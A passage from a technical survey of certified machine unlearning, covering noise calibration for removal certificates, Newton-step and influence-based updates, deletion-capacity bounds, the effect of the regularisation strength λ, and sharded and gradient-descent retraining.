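r²/(2σ²) + (r/σ) · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The certificate holds if this stays below ε except with probability δ. Since r and σ appear only as the ratio r/σ, doubling r means doubling σ. The usual choice is

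σ = (r/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

which is 4.34 · r/ε for δ = 0.0001. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, note that this formula assumes ε ≤ 1 and that larger values call for a calculation with the exact normal distribution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, use a certificate with one number μ in place of ε and δ. It requires the two models to be at least as hard to tell apart as a normal variable with mean 0 and one with mean μ. For a single release with the noise above, μ is simply r/σ.

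Each parameter gets its own noise, so the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. With 784 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this length is about 122r. The noise added for the certificate can therefore damage the model far more than the approximation error it hides.

The operator doesn't know the retrained model, so the operator scales the noise to the error bound rather than the actual error. In the one-parameter logistic regression of the previous section, the Newton step had an error of 0.0008 after removing ten samples. The better of the two bounds was 0.00084, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The other bound, which relied only on the penalty's curvature, was about 3,000. It requires a standard deviation of about 13,000, while the parameter's value is 1.4.

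*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that the operator can avoid some of this waste by computing r from the retained samples, rather than choosing it to cover every possible data set. Those samples are available in both unlearning and retraining, so both give the same σ. Differential privacy does not allow this shortcut because it compares data sets that share no fixed set of retained samples, and a noise level that depends on the data could itself reveal which data set was used.

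### Guo and colleagues: noise in the training objective

Guo and colleagues add noise during training, before any removal request. They draw a random vector b, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and train the model by minimizing F(θ) + b·θ. When a request arrives, they take a Newton step on the loss over the retained samples.

The step leaves a small gradient u where exact retraining would leave zero. Moving u to the other side of the equation shows why b can hide it: the updated model is the exact minimiser of the same retained objective with b − u in place of b. It is the model that retraining would have produced from a slightly different random draw. If ρ is an upper limit on the length of u, and does not depend on b, the certificate holds with

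σ = cρ/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

They also give a version with δ = 0, in which the noise vector has an average length of dρ/ε, compared with about c√d·ρ/ε when δ > 0. At d = 784, the length is 784ρ/ε for δ = 0 and about 123ρ/ε for δ = 0.0001, so accepting a small δ removes most of the noise.

For a batch of k removals, their worst-case bound is

‖u‖ ≤ 4γC²k² / (λ²(n − k))

where C limits the gradient of a single loss, γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative changes, and the inputs have length at most 1. The classical bound has λ³ and n² in the denominator instead of λ² and n. The two agree, because u is a gradient of the summed loss and not a distance between parameters. Dividing by the retained loss's curvature, which is at least λ(n − k), supplies the missing factor and gives an approximation error of at most 4γC²k²/(λ³(n − k)²).

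Removing the samples one at a time gives a better guarantee than removing them in a batch. The leftover gradients then add up, so the error bound for k removals is at most about k times the bound for one. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hessian, which the batch update computes only once and the single updates recompute for each removal.

The worst-case bound is strict. For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4, which reduces the bound to k²/(λ²(n − k)). With n = 12,000, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the certificate holds as long as the leftover gradient is at most σε/c = 2.28. A strong penalty of λ = 0.1 then allows the removal of 16 samples in one batch, or about 270 one at a time. With λ = 0.001, the bound for a single removal is already 83, so the certificate covers no removals.

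Guo and colleagues therefore derived a second bound from quantities that the operator can compute after each step:

‖u‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δ‖ · ‖XΔ‖

Here X is the matrix of retained inputs, ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and Δ is the actual Newton step. The worst-case bound assumes that every removed gradient has the maximum length and that the loss has no curvature beyond what the penalty adds. The bound above instead uses Δ, which is usually much shorter than those assumptions imply. The operator keeps a running total of the bounds and retrains with a fresh b when the next removal would push the total above σε/c.

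Guo and colleagues tested this on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST. The data-dependent bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case ones, so they allowed several orders of magnitude more removals. The running total grew roughly linearly, both for single removals and for batches of ten, but was still far above the true leftover gradient, which they could compute for comparison. Removing oddly shaped digits used much more of the budget than removing typical ones, because it required a larger change to the model's parameters.

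In three other experiments, they certified removal only for the last, linear layer of a larger model. For LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SST (film reviews), the lower layers had been trained on other data, so they required no removal. For SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), they trained the lower layers with differential privacy.

| Data | Time for one removal | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|
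| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

On LSUN, with a million images and ε = 1, the model could support more than 10,000 removals, or 1% of the data, before retraining. Its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% before any data was removed. On SVHN, at ε of about 0.1 and with support for ten removals, a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7% accuracy, while one that combined private lower layers with a certified top layer reached 71.2%.

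### Sekhari and colleagues: noise after the Newton step

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, moved the noise from training to removal. They also evaluated the result by its loss on new samples, whereas earlier work had used the training loss. Their method stores the trained model and its d × d Hessian. When a removal request arrives, it subtracts the forget set's curvature from the stored Hessian, takes the Newton step and adds Gaussian noise. This requires the removed samples but none of the retained ones, and the storage does not grow with n.

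The analysis assumes that each sample's loss, including the penalty, is λ-strongly convex, has a gradient with norm at most L, and has a Hessian that changes by at most M per unit of distance. Here L replaces G from the classical bound, and M is now a constant for one sample instead of a sum. The first two assumptions can both hold only in a region at most 2L/λ wide. Strong convexity makes the gradient change by at least λ per unit of distance, so in a wider region its norm would exceed L somewhere.

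Under these assumptions the classical argument gives

‖Newton step − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ 2ML²k² / (λ³n²)

and this is the r that goes into the formula for σ. The k in it has to be the largest forget set that the operator plans for, not the size of the current request. The certificate compares the result with a model retrained on the remaining data that then receives an empty request, and that model must get the same amount of noise.

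To see what the noise does to the model, Sekhari and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the expected loss on a new sample minus the lowest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. Moving the parameters by some distance raises the loss by at most L times that distance. The noise moves them by about √d·σ and the Newton step by at most about kL/(λn). Up to constants, the excess risk is therefore at most

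√d · ML³k²√(ln(1/δ)) / (λ³n²ε) + L²k/(λn)

The first term comes from the noise and the second from losing the samples.

### Why capacity falls as d^(1/4) and not as d^(1/2)

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest k for which the excess risk stays at or below 0.01, even if someone picks the worst possible forget set. Their result follows from the first term above. Write q for the fraction removed, k/n, and treat L, M and λ as constants. The noise is harmless as long as √d·q²/ε stays below some constant, so q can be as large as a constant times √ε/d^(1/4). With the factor for δ put back, the capacity is at least of order

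n√ε / (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4)

Differential privacy does not update the model after a removal, so its noise must mask the entire removal effect, which is of order q. A Newton step first removes most of the difference between the two models, leaving the noise to mask a remainder of order q². Without that step, √d·q/ε must stay below a constant, which gives a capacity of order nε/√(d ln(1/δ)).

The table illustrates this for n = 1,000,000, L = M = λ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. It counts only the risk added by the noise and limits that to 0.01. The last column is for the original model, released with enough noise to hide a removal effect of 2kL/(λn), the bound that Sekhari and colleagues prove.

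| d | Removals with a Newton step | Removals without an update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,700 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 3,390 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,070 | 1 |

When d grows a hundredfold, the last column falls by a factor of ten and the middle one by a factor of about three. The constants matter at least as much as d. With λ = 0.1 instead of 1, the 3,390 in the second row drops to 107, because the error bound contains 1/λ³. The scaling with d also holds only if L, M and λ stay fixed as d grows, which is unrealistic once d is close to n.

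Many losses are convex but not strongly convex. For these, Sekhari and colleagues add a penalty with weight λ. A small λ requires a lot of noise, and a large λ pulls the model away from the best parameters, so they choose a value that balances the two. The capacity depends on n and d as before, but it shrinks much faster as the acceptable excess risk α is reduced. It is proportional to α² with the balanced penalty, whereas the noise term allows a capacity proportional to √α when the loss is strongly convex. At α = 0.01, those factors are 0.0001 and 0.1. The definition of capacity fixes α at 0.01, so this difference is hidden in the constant.

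### Upper limits on deletion capacity

The figure of n/√d for differential privacy was at first a guarantee without a matching limit. Sekhari and colleagues could show only that, for some losses, removing even one sample is impossible when n is below a constant times √d/ε. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap. For convex losses the capacity is of order

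nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

and for strongly convex losses √α replaces α.

For the positive half of their proof, Huang and Canonne start from a known private training method whose excess risk contains a term of order √d/(ρn), where ρ now measures how much the output may depend on one sample. Protecting k samples at once requires ρ to be about ε/(k√(ln(1/δ))). Substituting this gives a term of k√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn), and setting it equal to α gives the capacity. For the negative half, they choose a linear loss, so that finding good parameters amounts to estimating the average of n vectors. Earlier work had proved a lower bound on the error of any estimate of such an average that is private with respect to a change in one sample. Huang and Canonne extend this bound to k changed samples, which isn't possible in general but works here because the loss is linear.

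Huang and Canonne state the limit for every method that stores nothing about the training data except the model. That may be too broad, since the proof treats such a method as differentially private, and a method that looks at the forget set need not be. For example, one can update a mean exactly using only the old mean, the number of samples and the removed values. Huang and Canonne also caution against reading their result as advice to ignore removal requests, because training a model to need no update already lowers its accuracy.

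For certified removal in general, Sekhari and colleagues prove that the capacity cannot exceed cn for some constant c below 1, even if the method can see all the retained data. Removals can raise the excess risk even when the update is exact and needs no noise. Suppose the samples are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the model estimates their mean with squared loss, so the best value is 0.5. Removing k samples that all equal 1 lowers the retrained mean to about 0.5 − k/(2(n − k)). The excess risk is the square of that shift, and it passes 0.01 once k exceeds n/6.

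Regehr and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea for smooth, strongly convex losses. They construct many data distributions whose best models are far apart, and choose the forget set so that the retained samples are almost always all zeros. A certified method must then produce nearly the same output for every distribution, so its output cannot be close to the best model for many of them.

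Sekhari and colleagues left the gap between n/d^(1/4) and cn as an open question. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) answers it with a capacity of order n√α, which does not fall as d grows and has the best possible dependence on n and α. The method runs gradient descent and then adds noise. Its capacity grows exponentially with the running time until it reaches that limit, so modest extra computation makes up for a large d. The factor d^(1/4) therefore comes from stopping after one Newton step and is not required for certified removal.

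### A cheaper update, and a leak through the choice of λ

In *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) replaced Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step with the influence estimate, which doesn't require computing a new matrix inverse for each removal request. For a model with d = 1,000 parameters, each request then takes on the order of a million operations (d²) instead of a billion (d³).

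Let B be the largest curvature of any sample's loss. In the notation used here, their error bound is

(k²/n²) · (2BL/λ² + ML²/λ³)

The two terms have the same origins as in the classical bound for the influence estimate. Both are of order k²/n², so the noise has the same order as for the Newton step, and the capacity is again of order n/d^(1/4). In this theory, the update that needs less computation is worse than the Newton step by only a constant factor, although the Newton step had already been much more accurate on large groups in experiments from 2019.

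They also extended the method to penalties that lack a second derivative at some points. The best known is the ℓ₁ penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. Their update first takes the influence step using the curvature of the loss alone, then moves to a nearby point with a lower penalty, with distance measured by the Hessian. The error is again of order k²/n², but the loss must now be strongly convex on its own, which excludes models with more parameters than samples. The method adds noise last, so the released model no longer has the exact zeros for which people usually choose this penalty.

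On the MNIST task of telling 3s from 8s, Suriyakumar and Wilson removed 5,000 samples one after another, about 40% of the data. Their method was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than Newton steps that recompute the inverse Hessian each time. It was 30 times faster than retraining for a model with an ℓ₁ penalty that predicts warfarin doses. Test accuracy fell only slightly in both cases.

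The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the running times, because Suriyakumar and Wilson fixed the noise level at 0.01 instead of computing it from their bound. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, L is 1, and the only guaranteed curvature comes from the penalty, with λ = 0.001 as in their main results. With about 12,000 samples, the bound is then roughly 0.7 after one removal and 25 million times larger after 5,000, so adding enough noise to certify removal under that bound would make the model useless.

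They also report a failure that affects the methods of Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues as much as their own. Practitioners often choose λ by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one whose model best predicts held-out samples. The removed samples influenced that choice, and none of these updates repeats the choice without them.

Their example again estimates a mean, with a choice between no penalty and an infinitely strong one that forces the estimate to zero. Let 999 samples equal −0.001 and one sample equal 1,000. The outlier makes the unpenalised mean a poor predictor of the other samples, so cross-validation selects the infinite penalty and the estimate is 0. If the outlier's owner then asks for its removal, the update keeps the infinite penalty and the estimate stays at 0. Repeating the whole procedure without the outlier would select no penalty and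 give −0.001. In this example, the gap is generally 1/n, while the noise for one removal is only of order 1/n², so for large n the noise is far too small to hide the gap.

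## What stronger regularisation buys and what it costs

The penalty (nλ/2)‖θ‖² adds curvature nλ in every direction, at every θ and for every data set. The early proofs rely on this curvature to keep the inverse Hessian small. The penalty also pulls the parameters towards zero, so a larger λ changes both the original model and the retrained model that the estimate is meant to match.

Researchers disagree about whether they are free to adjust λ. Suriyakumar and Wilson, like Sekhari and colleagues, add a penalty whenever a convex loss lacks the strong convexity that their proofs need. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* instead treats λ as a fixed modelling choice, because practitioners tune it for test performance.

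### What doubling λ does

If the penalty supplies all the guaranteed curvature, the classical error bound for the Newton step is proportional to 1/λ³. Doubling λ therefore divides both the bound and the noise needed for a certificate by eight. The bound on the removal effect is proportional to 1/λ, so it only halves, and the error bound falls fourfold relative to it. Suriyakumar and Wilson's bound for the influence estimate has one term in 1/λ² and one in 1/λ³, so doubling λ divides it by a factor between four and eight.

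Guo and colleagues add noise to the training objective and scale it to the leftover gradient, whose worst-case bound is proportional to 1/λ². Doubling λ therefore cuts the noise fourfold. The noise enters as a random term b·θ, which moves the trained parameters by roughly b divided by the curvature. If most of the curvature comes from the penalty, doubling λ also roughly doubles the curvature, so the disturbance to the parameters falls about eightfold. In the earlier example with 12,000 samples, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the number of certified removals from 16 to 33 in one batch, and from about 270 to about 1,050 one at a time.

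Stronger regularisation increases bias. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new samples. Adding the penalty to the expected loss moves the minimiser away from θ*. The new minimiser's excess risk is at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖², because otherwise θ* would have a lower penalised loss.

The table compares this limit with the excess risk from noise under Sekhari and colleagues' bound. It uses n = 1,000,000, d = 10,000, k = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, with ‖θ*‖ and the other constants set to 1.

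| λ | Limit on risk from bias | Limit on risk from noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0087 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.0011 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000009 | 0.500 |

The sum reaches its minimum of 0.057 when λ is about 0.085. This minimum is still well above the 0.01 that Sekhari and colleagues allow in their definition of deletion capacity.

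The same calculation shows why the capacity falls so quickly for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. With q = k/n, the bias limit is proportional to λ and the noise limit to √d·q²/λ³. They balance when λ is of order d^(1/8)·√q, and the excess risk is then of the same order. Halving the acceptable risk α means halving λ, which divides the permitted q by four. This is why the capacity of Sekhari and colleagues contains the factor α².

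Some bias is useful in practice because a small penalty reduces overfitting to a finite training set, so test loss usually falls at first as λ rises from zero. Beyond the λ with the lowest test loss, increasing λ still lowers the error bound but raises test loss.

### Experiments that vary λ

Guo and colleagues varied λ and the noise level σ together on the MNIST task of telling 3s from 8s. Raising either one allowed more removals before retraining and lowered test accuracy. At very high λ the penalty dominated the loss. The drop of about five points in their LSUN accuracy also comes from changing both settings, so it does not show how much the penalty alone lowered accuracy.

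To isolate the effect of λ on the influence estimate, Koh and colleagues retrained logistic regressions with a range of λ values on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a tenth of MNIST, removing up to a quarter of the data. As λ rose, the errors shrank and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects generally increased. This fits the theory, because a larger λ lowers the forget set's share of the curvature.

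Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, report accuracies at three values of λ. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from a linear classifier. Their method has no access to the retained data, so it estimates the retained Hessian from the trained model and the forget set.

| λ | Accuracy gap to retraining, test data | Accuracy gap to retraining, removed data |
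|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.0005 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.001 | 0 points | 0 points |

Ahmed and colleagues used a quadratic loss, for which a Newton step with the true Hessian is exact at any λ, so the gap in their experiment must come from the estimated Hessian. A larger λ can reduce that gap, because an error E in the Hessian changes its inverse by roughly H⁻¹EH⁻¹, which shrinks as the curvature grows. They instead attribute the improvement to a bound proportional to about 1/λ², adapted from Guo and colleagues, but that explanation does not fit the experiment. They also compare all three rows with a single retrained accuracy of 72%, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty made the retrained model better or worse.

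*Less Noise, Same Certificate* tests the Newton step on MNIST with noise calculated from λ alone. The noisy models stayed accurate at large λ, but at small λ their predictions were nearly random. Retraining was often most accurate at these small values. The noise in this experiment had to hide the removal of only one sample, so a larger forget set would make the problem worse.

Non-convex models have a similar trade-off. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), regularisation can reduce the noise needed per iteration, but too much may degrade the model.

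### The λ that predicts best

Rubinstein and Hopkins show that the problem at small λ gets worse as the data set grows. They evaluate the classical bound, Mk²G²/(2μ³), for logistic regression with independent, normally distributed inputs of variance one. Its three constants then have simple sizes:

- M, which limits how fast the Hessian changes, is of order n.
- G, the length of the largest single-sample gradient, is of order √d.
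- μ, the guaranteed curvature, is nλ, because the data's curvature vanishes for very large parameters.

Substituting these gives a bound of order

k²d/(n²λ³)

For a fixed λ this falls as n grows. But the λ that minimises test loss does not stay fixed. It is of order d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how noisy the data are, because a larger data set needs less help from a penalty. Putting λ = d/n into the bound gives

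k²n/d²

which grows with n. Collecting more data makes the guarantee worse, although the estimate itself gets better.

If n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 100, then λ = d/n = 0.0001 and the classical bound is of order 10⁶. The rate that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove for the Newton step with a random forget set is kd/n², which is of order 10⁻⁸. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their rate for λ = 0 and expect it to hold as long as λ does not grow with n. If n rises to 100 million with d and k unchanged, λ falls to 0.000001, the classical bound rises to 10⁸ and the Newton-step rate falls to 10⁻¹².

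Removing 100 random samples from the million moves the parameters by a distance of order 10⁻⁴. The classical bound is ten billion times larger than that, so it cannot show that the Newton step is better than leaving the model unchanged.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from λ. If the guaranteed curvature were of order n instead of nλ, the factor 1/λ³ = 10¹² would disappear and the classical bound would be of order 10⁻⁶. Removing the remaining factor of 100 requires a finer analysis of the gradients and of how the Hessian changes.

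Raising λ until the classical bound becomes useful would badly distort the model. To reduce the bound to 10⁻⁴, λ would have to be about 0.2, or 2,000 times the value of order d/n. In logistic regression with inputs of variance one, the average curvature of the unpenalised loss is at most about 0.25 per sample in any direction, so a penalty of 0.2 would shrink the parameters to roughly half their unpenalised size, or less.

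The values that Koh and colleagues chose by cross-validation are smaller still than d/n:

| Data set | d/n | Chosen λ | 1/λ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0064 | 0.00022 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Enron | 0.80 | 0.001 | 10⁹ |
| Dogfish | 1.14 | 0.022 | 9 × 10⁴ |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.001 | 10⁹ |
| CDR | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 10¹² |
| MultiNLI | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | 10¹² |

The chosen values are between 14 and 800 times smaller than d/n. The rule leaves out the noise factor and assumes inputs of variance one, so this does not contradict it. Koh and colleagues searched ten values between 0.0001 and 0.1 and chose the lowest for CDR and MultiNLI, where an even smaller value might have given better predictions.

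### When the data supply the curvature

In logistic regression, a sample with input x and predicted probability p adds curvature p(1 − p)(x·v)² in the direction of a unit vector v. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and still 0.09 at p = 0.9. If the inputs vary in every direction and many predicted probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, the total curvature is proportional to n. In the example with a million samples, it could easily be 100,000 in each direction, while the penalty adds nλ = 100. The penalty then barely changes the Hessian at the trained model, yet the classical proof includes only the penalty's contribution.

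The proof is this conservative because its curvature constant has to hold at every θ, even in flat regions far from both the original and the retrained model.

On some data sets, a smaller penalty also reduces the data's own curvature at the minimum, so the data do not make up for a small λ. This happens when the classes are separable, meaning that a linear model can classify every training sample correctly. Without a penalty, logistic regression then has no minimum, because larger parameters always reduce the loss. Suppose the model has one parameter and every sample has loss ln(1 + e^−θ). With λ = 0.01, the minimum is at θ ≈ 3.4, where the data's curvature is 0.032 per sample. With λ = 0.0001, it is at θ ≈ 7.2, where that curvature is only 0.0007. Cutting λ by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the data's curvature by a factor of 45.

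Another case is a rare feature that equals 1 in only ten of n = 10,000 samples and 0 in the rest. If its coefficient is fitted by least squares to a target of 1 in those ten samples, the data's curvature is 10 and the fitted coefficient is 10/(10 + nλ). Removing all ten samples sends the coefficient to zero, but the influence estimate captures only a fraction nλ/(10 + nλ) of this change.

| λ | Fitted coefficient | Shortfall of influence estimate | Absolute error |
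|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 91% | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.008 |

The stronger penalty cuts the error a hundredfold, but it also prevents the model from learning most of what the ten samples show.

When a model has more parameters than training samples, only the regularisation penalty constrains some directions in parameter space. On Dogfish, there are at least 248 such directions, and removing a quarter of the samples raises that minimum to 698.

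The penalty may not cover every direction. Koh and colleagues applied it to the feature weights but not to the intercept, the constant that a linear model adds to each prediction. Curvature in the intercept direction comes only from the data, so the usual lower bound of nλ does not strictly hold for their models.

### Bounds computed from the data

A bound that depends only on λ holds for every data set and needs no measurements. A bound that uses the Hessian can be far smaller, but the operator has to compute the Hessian for the data at hand. Where the curvature is measured also matters, because the Hessian at the original model may be larger than the Hessian nearby.

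*Less Noise, Same Certificate* handles this by limiting the parameters to a bounded region and finding the lowest curvature that the retained samples guarantee anywhere in it. Per sample, this curvature is

λ_R = c·s + λ

where s is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n for the n retained inputs, and c is a lower limit on the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For least squares c is 1, and for logistic regression it depends on how extreme the predictions can get. Replacing λ by λ_R in the bound for the Newton step multiplies the noise by

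(λ/λ_R)³

Let λ = 0.0001 and s = 0.1. If |x·θ| can reach 5, the predicted probabilities can reach 0.993, c is 0.0066, and the noise falls by a factor of about 450. If |x·θ| never exceeds 2, c is 0.105 and the noise falls by a factor of about 1.2 million. The bound can also remain finite at λ = 0, where the bound in λ alone is infinite.

The improvement disappears when s is zero, as it is for raw MNIST images, because some pixels are always blank. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* therefore projects the images onto 50, 25, 20 or 15 random directions before training. With noise based on λ_R, the Newton step could then approach the accuracy of retraining even at small λ, where noise based on λ alone made the predictions almost random. However, the projection discards information about the images. How to compute the retained data's curvature efficiently after each request remains an open question.

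Guo and colleagues' data-dependent bound doesn't require a minimum curvature. Their noise hides the leftover gradient rather than the distance between parameters, so they can skip the step in the classical proof that converts the gradient into a distance. Rubinstein and Hopkins do make this conversion, but their proof requires a minimum curvature only near the Newton step.

### Damping the inverse

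People who compute influence estimates sometimes add a constant to the Hessian only when they invert it. This is called damping, and it stops nearly flat directions from producing enormous steps. With damping strength τ per sample, the Newton step becomes

θ̂ + (H − C + nτI)⁻¹g

Damping changes only the estimate. Unlike regularisation, it does not add τ to the training objective, so the original and retrained models stay the same. In a direction where the retained loss has curvature h, damping multiplies the step by h/(h + nτ). With τ = 0.01, this leaves 96% of the step when h/n = 0.25, but only 9% when h/n = 0.001. As τ grows, the estimate returns to the original model and the relative error approaches 100%.

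Damping and a stronger training penalty affect the rare feature differently. At λ = 0.0001, the undamped Newton step correctly moves its coefficient from 0.91 to zero, because the loss is quadratic. If the training penalty stays the same but damping raises the total added curvature to what λ = 0.01 would supply, the step covers 1% of the distance and leaves the coefficient at 0.90. Training with λ = 0.01 from the start would have given a coefficient of 0.09, which an undamped Newton step would have removed exactly.

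Damping also breaks the classical error bound. Write A for the undamped Hessian H − C and Δ for the damped step, so that AΔ = g − nτΔ. The gradient left at the end of the step is then

r = ∫₀¹ [A(θ̂ + tΔ) − A] Δ dt − nτΔ

The integral is the usual remainder, of order k² in the worst case. The new term is of order k, so for small forget sets it can be much larger than the error that damping was meant to control. Converting r into a distance still requires dividing by the curvature of the real retained loss, which does not include τ. Damping does little harm if nτ is small compared with the curvature in the directions that g affects. Koh and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same λ in the objective and in the inverse. The bounds in 1/λ³ apply only when the penalty appears in both, so they do not hold with τ in place of λ.

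## Retraining and other removal methods compared as the forget set grows

The influence estimate and the Newton step both become less accurate as the number of removed samples, k, grows. Some other methods have no error at any k, and others let the operator reduce the error by computing for longer. These methods usually need more computation or storage, so the best choice depends on k.

### Exact retraining and the data it needs

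Retraining has no approximation error, and the computation it requires hardly depends on k. One step of gradient descent computes a gradient with d entries for each of the n − k retained samples, so T₀ steps take about T₀(n − k)d operations. Removing 10% of the data reduces this computation by about 10%. Regehr and colleagues name storage as the main drawback of retraining, because the operator has to keep the full data set.

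The trained model and the forget set are not always enough to determine what retraining would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different data sets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same removal. For example, suppose the model is the mean of n numbers, that mean is 0, and the forget set is a single 1. The retrained mean is −1 when n = 2 and about −0.001 when n = 1,000. Storing n as well is enough for a mean, but most of the methods below need the data or something of similar size.

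### Sharded retraining

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated") training, which splits the data into S equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each sample affects only one model, so removing it requires retraining only that model.

The saving shrinks quickly as k grows. If the removed samples fall into shards at random, each one misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

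S · [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k]

The table gives this as a share of all shards, which is also roughly the cost relative to full retraining.

| k | 20 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% |

When k = 3S samples are removed at random, about e⁻³, or 5%, of the shards are unaffected. With 20 shards, 60 random removals therefore require retraining nearly all of them, even if n is a million. If the forget set has one sample in every shard, 20 removals require retraining them all.

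More shards postpone this point but weaken the models, because each learns from less data. On three fairly simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points when Bourtoule and colleagues used more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of images whose true class was among the five best guesses fell by 16 points on average, from 93%. Averaging the models' predictions instead of counting votes reduced the loss to 12 points.

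They also divide each shard into slices, add the slices to the training one by one, and save the model before each addition. Retraining can then restart just before the first slice that contains a removed sample. On average this makes a single removal at most 1.5 times faster. With many removals, one of them usually lies in an early slice, so the speedup disappears. Bourtoule and colleagues respond that real requests are rare, on the order of one per million samples.

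Sharded retraining is exact only in the sense that it reproduces the sharded model that training without the forget set would have given. That model can predict worse than the single model θ̂₋ₖ, and the operator accepts this drawback before any removal request.

### Gradient steps from the old model

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) keeps a single model and runs gradient descent on the loss over the retained data, starting at the old model θ̂. After a set number of steps, it adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error.

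The old model is a good place to start. With G again the length of the largest single-sample gradient and nλ as the guaranteed curvature, the retrained model is no further away than

kG/(λn)

Each gradient step then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. In a direction with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the retained loss. With the best η, the slowest directions shrink by the factor

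γ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

For a quadratic loss this follows from the previous sentence, and a standard result extends it to other smooth, strongly convex losses. After T steps,

‖θ_T − θ̂₋ₖ‖ ≤ γ^T · kG/(λn)

To bring the error down to r, the operator therefore needs

T = ln(kG/(λnr)) / ln(1/γ)

Because k appears only inside the logarithm, doubling it adds a fixed number of steps. With κ = 10, γ is 0.82 and doubling k adds between three and four steps. If the data's curvature is at most 0.25 per sample and λ is 0.001, κ can be as large as 251, and doubling k adds 87 steps. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, a much weaker dependence than the factor 1/λ³ in the classical bound for the Newton step.

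A single Newton step has an error bound proportional to k², and if that bound is too large, the operator can only add more noise or continue with another method. Gradient descent can instead run for as long as necessary, and each further step multiplies the error bound and the required noise by γ. The operator can also measure progress, because the distance to the retrained model is at most the length of the current gradient divided by nλ.

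Repeating the Newton step reduces the error much faster. If e is the distance to the retrained model before a step, the distance afterwards is at most (M/2μ)e², where M and μ are the constants of the classical bound. So the worst-case error is proportional to k² after one step, k⁴ after two and k⁸ after three. In the earlier logistic regression with 800 and 200 samples, removing 100 samples with label 0 left an error of 0.138 after one Newton step. A second step reduced it to 0.0069 and a third to 0.00002.

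The bound for repeated Newton steps shrinks only if MkG/(2μ²) is below 1, so for large k it gives no guarantee, however many steps follow. The second step also requires the Hessian at a new point, and computing it from the retained samples takes about nd² operations, about the same as d gradient steps.

### How much a head start saves

Retraining from scratch uses the same gradient steps but starts at some distance D from the retrained model. Subtracting one step count from the other gives the number of steps that the old model saves:

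ln(λnD/(kG)) / ln(1/γ)

A head start saves the same number of steps whatever the target error r, so the saving is a small part of the total when r is very small. Neel and colleagues likewise find that, for a single removal, retraining takes about log(εn/√d) more steps than their update, up to a constant, at any accuracy. That logarithm is about 10 for n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 1.

Starting from the old model takes more computation than retraining from scratch if the old model is further from the target than the starting point of a fresh run. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* shows that removing a single sample unlike the rest can cause this. For example, if 999 numbers are close to zero and the last one is a billion, their mean is about a million. Removing the billion brings the mean close to zero, so zero would have been a much better starting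 point than the old mean. The paper proposes training the original model with a robust form of gradient descent, which keeps the starting point good whatever the forget set contains. This also protects against attackers who plant samples whose removal would otherwise require lengthy retraining.

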